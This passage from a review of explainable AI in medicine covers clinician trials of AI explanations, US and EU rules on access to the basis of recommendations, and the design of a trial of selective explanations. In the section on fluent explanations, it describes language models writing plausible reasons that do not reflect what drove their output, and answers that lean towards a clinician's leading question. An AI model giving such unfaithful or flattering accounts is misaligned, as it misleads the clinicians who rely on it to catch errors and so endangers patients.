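Visual explanations had a more clearly positive effect in a trial with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Yesil (2026) describes the results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The journal paper appears to be the final version of a study that Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) summarised in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, as the design and number of participants are the same.

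Each participant looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a clinician's accuracy from, for example, 80% to about 88%. Part of this gain comes from the prediction, since the comparison is with no AI. But Gaube and colleagues also report that annotated advice reduced underreliance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

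The annotations probably helped for the same reason as the retinal boxes, since a clinician who sees the blood has little left to judge. Correct annotated advice shortened reading by 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

Underreliance did more harm than overreliance, partly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. With 40 right predictions and ten wrong ones, rejecting one in ten of the right ones loses as many correct diagnoses as following four in ten of the wrong ones. When the AI is this accurate, a display designed only to prevent overreliance could do more harm than good. The trial showed annotations for a whole session or not at all, so it did not test whether clinicians would have gained as much from seeing them only on difficult scans.

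### Asking in one's own words

In these four studies, the researchers decided what the explanation would cover. With a conversational system, a radiologist who suspects a different tumour can ask why the model ruled it out. Conversation is the most flexible form of on-request explanation, and doctors could type similar questions into MYCIN. A conversational system could also give surprised clinicians the specific comparison with the usual treatment that Jacobs and colleagues recommended.

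Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, interviewed 12 clinicians and watched them work through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians typed plenty of detail about the patient but mostly asked simple questions to look something up or confirm what they thought. They scanned the answer, picked out one confirming cue and moved on. A physician who reads explanations this way will rarely discover that the advice is wrong.

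A small change to the task led clinicians to engage more deeply. In the second phase of the study, five of them first wrote a referral note to a specialist and then gave the note to the model as their question. This was familiar work that required them to set out the case before they saw an answer. The approach is still only a promising idea, because this phase had just five participants and did not measure accuracy.

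The clinicians also reacted to visual layouts of the AI's reasoning and discussed voice systems. They found it easier to inspect, compare and criticise reasoning in a visual layout than in a conversation. Voice disrupted their attention, and they considered it less practical for receiving advice. They also disliked layered screens, which is a problem for designs that hide details behind clicks. A single screen with one optional section might satisfy both these clinicians and those in Bristol who wanted to click for more detail. Rahdari and colleagues compared reactions to these formats but did not test a policy for when an explanation should appear.

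Conversing with an AI model can also take time. Rahdari and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which 92 physicians scored higher on treatment and management decisions with GPT-4 but spent longer on each case.

A clinician's wording can also affect the answer. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes an experiment that added misleading cues to radiology questions, such as a prominent but irrelevant fact. Without these cues, the models averaged 84.8% accuracy on text questions and 59.5% on questions with images, and the cues reduced accuracy by up to 21.1%. The experiment did not involve requests for explanations, but a doctor who asks "Isn't this pneumonia?" might similarly receive an argument for pneumonia because of how she asked.

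### Fluent explanations that are not the model's reasons

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its output. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program printed the rules it had used. A language model writes a new explanation each time, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the recommendation.

In the skin study, GPT-4V was asked to justify predictions made by a separate image-recognition model, so its written explanations were at best guesses about how that model reached them. When the image-recognition model misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. If a patient had asked a follow-up question, GPT-4V would probably have produced more arguments for melanoma.

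Using one model for both jobs, as in the radiology experiment, doesn't solve the problem. Spitzer and colleagues cite research which found that explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so they are of little help in verifying its reasoning. Suppose a model has learned to associate melanoma with rulers, because doctors often place a ruler next to a suspicious mole before photographing it. Given a photo with a ruler, it predicts melanoma and writes that the border is irregular. The dermatologist looks at the border, agrees that it is slightly irregular and accepts the prediction. Checking the border told her something about the mole, but it didn't reveal that the model had relied on the ruler.

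Unfaithful explanations can still be useful. If an explanation mentions blood that a doctor had missed, it doesn't matter much whether the blood caused the model's prediction. Faithfulness matters when a doctor uses the explanation to judge whether the model has made a mistake, which is the purpose of showing explanations when the model is uncertain.

Physicians may not notice errors in an AI's explanation. In the radiology experiment, when GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning contained an error and 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct. Some of them had probably reached the diagnosis on their own, but the errors did not seem to make them less likely to give it.

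Conversational explanations on request carry a particular risk, because a persuasive answer may remove a justified doubt that led the clinician to ask. A safer system could respond with evidence the clinician can inspect, such as the relevant area of the scan or similar past cases. Some risk would remain, since similar images in the mole experiment misled the public less than written explanations did, but somewhat more than the prediction alone.

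## American and European rules on access to the basis of a recommendation

Some of the main American and European rules on medical AI require that clinicians be able to find out what a recommendation is based on, but none requires an explanation to appear automatically with every recommendation. A design that shows explanations on request therefore has a good chance of complying. A design that shows them only when the model is uncertain, with no way to request them, is riskier because clinicians can't see the basis for recommendations above the confidence threshold. The rules don't mention selective display, so these conclusions, and similar ones below, are interpretations of more general wording.

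### The American condition of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if its intended purpose meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
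3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

A developer can still sell software that fails the fourth condition, but the software then counts as a device, so the condition is not a general duty to explain. A tool that analyzes chest X-rays is a device under the first condition, however good its explanations are. The antidepressant prototype is a better candidate for the exemption because it works from the patient's record.

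*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) interpretation of the conditions. This guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways. Most of the information that the FDA recommends describes the product in general, such as its purpose, its inputs and how the developer validated it, and much of this can go in the labelling. But the FDA also recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing data. In one example, software uses how far a patient with chronic lung disease walks to suggest follow-up options. It compares the patient's step counts with those of similar patients and points out days with no data.

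In two further examples, the FDA classes a program as a device because it doesn't give clinicians enough information about the basis of its recommendations. The first program lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, give details of the training and validation data, or tell clinicians which variables most influenced a recommendation. The second ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

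In both examples, the problem is that clinicians can't get the information at all. To avoid information overload, the 2026 guidance also recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and "making additional detail available as appropriate". None of the FDA's examples involves an explanation behind a button, but a short summary with a button for the full explanation fits this description well. A bare recommendation with everything else behind the button is less certain to comply, because the FDA wants some patient-specific information in the output.

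A tool that explains only its uncertain recommendations, with no way to request other explanations, would probably fail the condition. Suppose it recommends antidepressants for 100 patients and explains only the 30 recommendations with confidence below 90%. A psychiatrist who doubts one of the other 70 would have no explanation for it, much like a clinician using the mammogram program. That program had other defects, so the missing case explanation might not have been decisive alone. But the condition covers the recommendations that the software presents, with no exception for confident ones. An explanation button on all 100 recommendations would remove most of the legal risk and add little reading time.

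Showing explanations only when the model's confidence is low can also leave clinicians unaware of missing data. A model might fill in a missing blood test with an average value and still produce a prediction with 95% confidence. To follow the FDA's recommendation, the software would have to report the missing test even when confidence is too high to trigger an explanation.

It is less clear whether the explanation has to be faithful to how the software reached its recommendation. The Act refers to the basis for the recommendation, which a language model's written reasons may not reveal. A developer could argue that these reasons, together with the patient's data and the relevant studies, let a clinician judge the recommendation independently. But the FDA says clinicians benefit from understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient, which they can't learn from invented reasons.

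### Time-critical decisions and the 2026 revision

The FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Critics had argued that the 2022 version went beyond the Act. They included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for explanations.

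| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail conditions 3 and 4 | Fail condition 4 |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails condition 3 | Still fails condition 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores for a disease | Fail condition 3 | The same policy covers some, such as a score for future cardiovascular events |
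| Causes of automation bias | Single answers and urgency | Urgency |
| Description of the method | The logic or methods used | The general approach, in detail suited to the user |
| Information overload | No advice | Put the most useful information first |

Cooley says the FDA's policy on single recommendations allows such software to count as exempt. This slightly overstates the policy, because the software still fails the third condition and the FDA is only choosing not to enforce the requirements.

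The change on time-critical decisions is smaller than it looks because software must meet all four conditions. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to urgency under the third condition. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirmed in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency still counts under the fourth. They gave the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events, which can benefit from the enforcement policy if it predicts long-term risk but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

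The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device whether its explanation appears always, on request or only when the model is unsure. The AI Clinician, which recommends doses for the next four hours, would probably be one too. Selective explanation could save seconds in these settings, but it can't qualify the software for the exemption. The guidance doesn't specify what devices must explain, so a developer would have to settle that under the FDA's other device rules.

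The FDA is concerned about urgency because of automation bias. Cooley criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 paper, but later research gives the concern some support. For example, pathologists relied on AI advice slightly more under time pressure. The FDA was probably also right to drop its earlier claim that a single answer is riskier than a list. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, a list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong first choice.

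A decision can be rushed even when it isn't urgent. The FDA treats the choice of a depression treatment as not time-critical and assumes the clinician has enough time to assess the underlying studies. The primary care clinicians who tried the antidepressant prototype said they had no time for such checks during an appointment. The condition requires the software to enable a review but doesn't require anyone to carry one out, and clinicians often leave available information unread. An on-request explanation could therefore satisfy the condition while having almost no effect on decisions. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. Such a test would be more informative if it recorded whether clinicians open the explanation and understand it under normal time pressure.

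### Source attributes in electronic health records

A separate American rule covers software that developers submit for certification as part of an electronic health record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the rule in January 2024. ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) describes the rule as a response to the growing use of predictive algorithms in health care. According to the National Law Review, it replaced an older standard for decision support, which expired at the start of 2025.

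The rule distinguishes predictive tools, which use relationships learned from data, from tools that apply set rules. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) gives an example of the second kind, a tool that recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks because a national guideline does. Under ONC's *Decision Support*, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product must provide its source attributes, which are general facts such as its intended use, training data and performance in validation. A sepsis predictor's source attributes might include the fact that the developer trained it only on adults, but a doctor couldn't learn from them why it flagged a particular patient.

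The software must present these attributes in plain language and indicate when information is unavailable, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. It must give users access to the attributes but need not display them automatically. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) summarises the proposed version as requiring that software "enable a user to review" them. Recommendations, by contrast, must appear while the user is interacting with the technology, according to the regulation's text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024).

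A link to a page of source attributes would therefore plausibly satisfy the rule. Hiding that page until the model is uncertain would not satisfy it, because users couldn't review the attributes the rest of the time. But a developer could keep the page available at all times and show case explanations only when the model is uncertain, since the rule doesn't cover case explanations. Some people who see the recommendations may also lack access to the page. Mondaq describes a requirement to let "a limited set of identified users" record, change and access the attributes, and a hospital might choose its IT staff as those users.

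In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes requirement as part of a deregulatory package known as HTI-5. The 2024 requirement stands unless a final rule removes it, so developers should check the current regulation before designing around it. Even if the requirement is removed, the FDA's fourth condition will still apply to anyone who wants the exemption.

### The European Union's AI Act

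The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its main duties on high-risk systems. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Medical AI can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The requirements for devices could change before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move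 medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

Three articles of the Act concern explanations. Its term for the developer is "provider", and its term for the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, is "deployer". The last two columns of the table are interpretation.

| Article | Main requirement | Explanation on request | Explanation only when uncertain, with no way to ask |
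|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with the help of instructions | Probably complies | Might comply if the instructions explain the trigger and the output is clear without an explanation |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively while using it | Probably complies | Doubtful for confident recommendations |
| 86 | Some affected people can obtain an explanation of a decision from the deployer | Does not settle the matter | Does not settle the matter, but may leave the hospital with less to tell the patient |

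Article 13 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns information about the system as a whole. The instructions for use must cover topics such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that explanations of individual outputs are not compulsory for every system. If a system offers explanations selectively, the instructions should at least state what a missing explanation means, so that clinicians don't take it as reassurance.

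Article 14 is harder to satisfy when a system shows explanations only if the model is uncertain. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A radiologist who gets an unexplained label at 95% confidence can still reject it, but has less information for making that decision. Oversight measures only have to be appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could argue that the scan itself is enough to check the label. That argument is stronger for bleeding that a radiologist can see on the scan than for a predicted risk of stopping an antidepressant. A provider with evidence that its explanations make people follow wrong advice could also argue that hiding them improves oversight.

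Article 86 gives rights to patients, not clinicians. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The patient can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient whom a triage system placed too low in the queue might qualify, but one whose retinal photograph was misread probably would not, because the software is high-risk as a medical device, not as a use listed in Annex III. Article 86 is also in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, so the postponement may affect it differently.

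This right applies on request and doesn't determine what the triage nurse must see at the time. The hospital has to explain the decision, including the nurse's own reasons, and might be able to do so without the model's feature weights. It would be better prepared to explain the decision if the software stored an explanation for every recommendation, including explanations it never displayed, and storing them takes none of the nurse's time. The record should also show which explanations the nurse opened, so that the hospital doesn't tell a patient that the decision was based on reasons nobody had read.

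## What a trial of adaptive explanations must measure

None of the experiments described above compared all the main ways of showing clinicians the same explanation. A trial that did so would need five groups of clinicians, or arms.

| Arm | When the explanation appears |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Always-on | With every recommendation |
| On-request | When the clinician clicks |
| Uncertainty-triggered | When the model's confidence is below the threshold |
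| Random | On randomly chosen cases, as often as in the triggered arm |

Every arm would use the same cases, model and explanation content, and every clinician would see the recommendation and the model's confidence. Once clinicians learn that explanations appear only below 90%, they can infer from each explanation that the model is unsure. If the other arms hid the confidence, the triggered arm might do best for that reason alone. However, a clinician who sees "91%" beside a label may be less reassured by a missing explanation than one who sees no number, so the trial could understate the danger of such reassurance in systems that hide their confidence.

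Each clinician should stay in one arm throughout the trial, because a radiologist who switched displays from scan to scan would carry habits from one display to another.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Always-on and none | Whether the explanations help at all |
| On-request and always-on | What clinicians gain or lose by choosing for themselves |
| Triggered and random | Whether the model's uncertainty picks out the cases where explanations help |
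| Triggered and none, unflagged cases only | Whether a missing explanation reassures clinicians |
| Random and always-on, cases explained in both | Whether clinicians use explanations differently when they are rarer |

Researchers have some experience with the simpler comparisons. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, predicted that supporting explanations shown only when trust was low would work better than the same explanations shown every time. The random arm is less familiar but important. A triggered display shows fewer explanations than an always-on one, and it shows them only on selected cases. If it did better, the reason might simply be that clinicians were less tired. The random arm shows equally few explanations but on randomly chosen cases, so only the choice of cases can explain a difference between the triggered and random arms. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, triggered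 explanations helped clinicians catch six more errors than no explanations did, while the same number of explanations placed at random would have helped them catch about two more.

Unflagged cases can be compared because the clinician sees the same thing in both arms, a confident recommendation with no explanation. If clinicians in the triggered arm follow more of the wrong recommendations, the most likely cause is that they have learned to treat a missing explanation as a sign that the model is certain. The random arm provides a check, because whether an explanation appears there doesn't depend on the model's certainty.

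Five arms make ten pairs. If researchers tested every pair at the usual 5% level, they would have a good chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. They should choose two or three main comparisons before the trial starts.

### Why opened explanations can look harmful

Clinicians open on-request explanations more often on hard cases, so comparing the cases in which they opened the explanation with those in which they didn't is misleading.

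Suppose clinicians in the on-request arm read 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. They are right on 95% of the easy cases with or without an explanation. On the hard cases, an explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 70%. They open the explanation on 40 easy cases and 120 hard ones.

| | Cases | Right diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-request arm, explanation opened | 160 | 122 | 76% |
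| On-request arm, explanation not opened | 840 | 770 | 92% |
| On-request arm, all cases | 1,000 | 892 | 89.2% |
| No-explanation arm, all cases | 1,000 | 880 | 88.0% |

The explanations seem to lower accuracy by 16 points, even though they never did any harm and often helped. The bias can also make explanations look more helpful than they are. If careful clinicians open more explanations, accuracy that comes from the clinicians' care will seem to come from the explanations.

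Comparing whole arms avoids both problems because researchers assigned the displays at random. They should count every case in the arm to which they assigned the clinician, even if the clinician never used the button. In the example, this gives the true effect of offering the button, a gain of 1.2 points. The effect of reading an explanation is larger because clinicians opened only 160 explanations. Dividing the 12 extra correct diagnoses by 160 gives an average gain of 7.5 points per opened explanation. This calculation is valid only if the button has no effect on cases where the clinician doesn't use it.

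### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy doesn't show how clinicians used the advice, so the trial also needs the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both require the clinician to give a first judgement, see the advice and then give a final judgement. In the notation that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, they are:

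Relative AI reliance = CAIR ÷ CA

Relative self-reliance = CSR ÷ IA

- **CA** is the number of cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right.
- **CAIR** is the number of those in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- **IA** is the number of cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong.
- **CSR** is the number of those in which the clinician kept the right answer.

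In the earlier example, the radiologist is right on 80 of 100 scans and the software is right on 90. The software alone is right on 18 scans, and the radiologist alone is right on eight. The table shows invented results for two displays.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first judgements corrected by right advice | 9 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 67% |
| Right first judgements kept against wrong advice | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
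| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 38% |
| Right final diagnoses | 87 | 87 |

The explanation made the radiologist more willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice. Accuracy didn't change, because the radiologist corrected three more mistakes but also made three more new ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. If only one of these measures had been reported, the examples would have looked like a success or a failure, depending on the measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

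Both measures leave out the 74 scans on which the radiologist and the software agree, since agreement alone doesn't show reliance. But the radiologist and the software are both wrong on two of these scans. A good explanation might help here by showing that the software's reason for the diagnosis is weak, which could lead the radiologist to reconsider. A trial should therefore count shared errors, and how often clinicians correct them, as a third result.

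### Recording a first judgement changes the experiment

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is itself an intervention. It reduced overreliance in the timed alien task, so a trial that made everyone answer first could hide the overreliance that a display would cause in ordinary use.

Requiring a first judgement would disrupt some clinicians' work more than others'. *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study with physicians who had tried a decision support system, found that many preferred to finish their own assessment before looking at the recommendation. Others started from the recommendation, and the requirement would change how they work.

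One solution is to ask a random half of the clinicians in each arm for a first judgement. Researchers can then calculate the two reliance measures for that half and check whether the other half makes different final decisions. They can still estimate average overreliance for the other half. If 20% of clinicians without AI give a certain wrong diagnosis, and 45% give it when the AI recommends it, the advice misled about 25% of them.

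### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), collected first judgements in a separate session. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and then with its estimate and an explanation. Sessions were at least 24 hours apart. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of images from the model's training data.

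| Display | Mean error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 days |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimate helped considerably, but the further gain from explanations could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.6). The average also hides large differences between clinicians. With explanations, six of the ten became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this spread is probably noise, since a clinician's average over 65 images could shift by a couple of days by chance. Age, experience and the other things the researchers asked about before the final session did not predict who would benefit.

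One clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that they did not reveal the algorithm's predictions because the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought." An explanation can affect whether a clinician looks at the advice, which is a reason to log every click.

An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues counted a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's final estimate was closer to the model's than their first estimate was. This reliance was appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than the clinician's first one. Relying on a less accurate estimate was overreliance, and not relying on a more accurate one was underreliance. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

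The definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "right" answer, but under it an improvement can count as a mistake. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician first says 200 and the model predicts 230. The model is further from the truth, so a clinician who moves to 205 counts as overrelying on it, even though the clinician's error fell from 10 days to 5. A trial should also report the change in error.

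The researchers also calculated the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician's estimate moved towards the model's, divided by the original gap between the two. It is 0 for a clinician who ignores the model and 1 for one who adopts its estimate. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them (*p* = 0.58). A measure like this would also suit drug doses, where clinicians often follow part of the advice instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

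The study has two weaknesses that a new trial should avoid. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice could account for any improvement in the last session. Ten participants were also too few to measure time precisely. Clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 with them. The paper's claim that explanations "did not slow participants" is too strong, because the data are also consistent with a delay of several seconds.

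### Results that need to stand alone

An average over all cases would hide the failures that matter most for selective explanation. The trial should therefore report these results separately:

- **Confident errors.** In the triggered arm, these wrong recommendations never get an explanation.
- **All unflagged cases.** Besides following more wrong advice here, clinicians might reject right advice that an explanation would have supported.
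- **Subgroups of patients.** The model may be poorly calibrated for some of them, such as patients over 80.
- **Levels of experience.** An explanation that an expert can check may simply persuade a beginner, as Xu argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Confident errors are the hardest of these to study because they are rare. Suppose researchers want to know how often clinicians follow them, expect the answer to be about 50%, and want a 95% confidence interval of 10 percentage points either way. The standard formula for the number of readings is

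*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

where *p* is the expected rate and *m* is the margin. If confident errors make up 2% of cases, 96 readings of confident errors require 4,800 readings in total. That is for one arm. If patients over 80 make up a tenth of cases, the same precision for them alone would take 48,000.

Comparing arms is even harder. Suppose clinicians follow 50% of confident errors with always-on explanations and 52% with triggered ones, based on 96 readings of such errors in each arm. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points better to 16 points worse with triggered explanations. A paper could truthfully report "no significant difference", and a hospital could then adopt a display that was much more dangerous. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase in followed errors they could tolerate and test whether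 they can rule it out. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 770 confident errors per arm, or roughly 38,000 readings.

The formula also assumes that the readings are independent. If 12 clinicians each read eight confident errors, there are 96 readings, but a clinician who follows one error is more likely to follow the next. With a correlation of 0.1 between the same clinician's answers, the 96 readings carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. If everyone reads the same eight errors, the result may also reflect those eight scans more than confident errors in general.

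Researchers can reduce the number of readings they need by adding confident errors to the set of cases. If these make up 10% of cases instead of 2%, 960 readings provide 96 of them. But clinicians may notice that the model's high confidence is often misplaced and become warier than they would be at work. It is better to recruit many clinicians and give each of them only one or two confident errors, drawn from a large pool.

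Clinicians' patience also limits how many cases each can read. The experiments in *Do as AI say* used only eight so that enough physicians would finish. Recruiting a large sample is possible, however. For *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians from 21.5% of the country's clinics. The physicians made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, shown to some as an AI prediction and to others as the result of a common urine test. If 400 clinicians each read 50 cases, including two confident errors, each of the five arms would have 160 readings of confident errors.

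### Time, workload and harm

Current studies measure only part of what a hospital would need to know. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI models, in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They observe that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. The studies averaged 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Only seven of the 82 appeared in journals devoted mainly to health care. The review excluded studies of simulated AI, including some of the most carefully controlled experiments, so it probably makes the field look a little weaker than it is.

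Questionnaires can't replace measurements of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

A trial of selective explanations should record at least the following.

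A trial should measure the total time spent on each case until it is finished, including second opinions, corrected reports and repeat scans. One extra ten-minute discussion with a colleague would more than cancel the nearly seven minutes that triggered explanations saved the radiologist with sixty scans.

The trial should log which clinician opened each explanation, since a few clinicians may account for most of the requests. It should also log how long each explanation was open and whether the AI's advice was right.

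A **false trigger** is an explanation that appears although the recommendation is right. Most explanations shown in the beer and book review tasks were false triggers. A false trigger might still help by persuading a doubtful clinician to accept good advice. The trial should record how often this happens and how often the explanation causes the clinician to reject the advice instead.

A trial should measure workload, because showing explanations on request adds clicks and triggering them automatically can add pop-ups. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of physicians' attitudes, found 13 studies that reported workflow obstacles, including excessive clicks, pop-ups and screens that would not advance until the user dealt with an alert. Researchers should count interruptions and ask clinicians how demanding the work felt.

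A trial must measure harm to patients as well as accuracy, because an accuracy table counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as one error each. In a reader study, where nobody treats the patients, independent specialists can grade how serious each mistake would have been without knowing which display the clinician saw. In a live trial, researchers can track delayed diagnoses and unnecessary procedures. They also need a way to establish the correct diagnosis that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a biopsy. If clinicians who have seen the AI's recommendation also supply the final diagnosis, the trial will count some of the AI's errors as correct.

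### Behaviour that changes with use

A display that works in its first week may not work in its sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

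Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of algorithmic advice that a longer trial could estimate. The definitions work equally well for a way of displaying explanations. Suppose researchers measure clinicians' accuracy in the sixth month of a trial.

| Clinicians' history with the display | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Get it for the first time in month six | 86% |
| Had it from the start | 83% |
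| Had it until month six, then lost it | 78% |

The immediate effect is the 6-point gain for first-time users. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of 3 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 3-point gain of long-term users over clinicians who never had the display. The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who have just lost the display and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 2 points, which suggests that some skill has faded.

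An ordinary trial would report only the 3-point gain and miss that the benefit had halved. The cause might be growing overreliance or growing indifference to the advice, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The two reliance measures would also help, because overreliance should lower relative self-reliance, while indifference should lower relative AI reliance.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to estimate all four effects. Some clinicians have the display throughout, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. This design needs more clinicians than simple parallel arms to estimate the global effect with the same precision, so a trial with few participants may do better with parallel arms.

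Researchers should not switch the display on and off at random from case to case, even though this would yield far more comparisons per clinician. A clinician who sees the display on half of the cases develops different habits from one who sees it always or never, so the results can be biased estimates of what happens under either of those conditions. For the same reason, comparing explained and unexplained cases within the random arm of the proposed trial would not show what happens when explanations appear every time.

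Two experiments with 223 physicians suggest that clinicians may not correct bad habits even when they see how patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

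| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians concluded that the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. In the second, they also thought a useless drug was considerably beneficial.

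In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions may have kept them from seeing that the "low sensitivity" label was wrong. They gave the drug to fewer patients with that label, so only about 48% of these patients would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the others, which made the label seem right. This can't explain the results of the second experiment, in which 70% of each group recovered on average whatever the physician did.

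The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to a classification may be sensible when one knows nothing else about a disease. The physicians also saw no explanations. But selective explanation could mislead clinicians in a similar way. If they check flagged recommendations more carefully, they will find more errors among them, and may conclude that the unflagged ones are safer than they are. Researchers can test for this by asking clinicians at the end of the trial how often they think the unflagged recommendations were wrong, and comparing their answers with the true rate.

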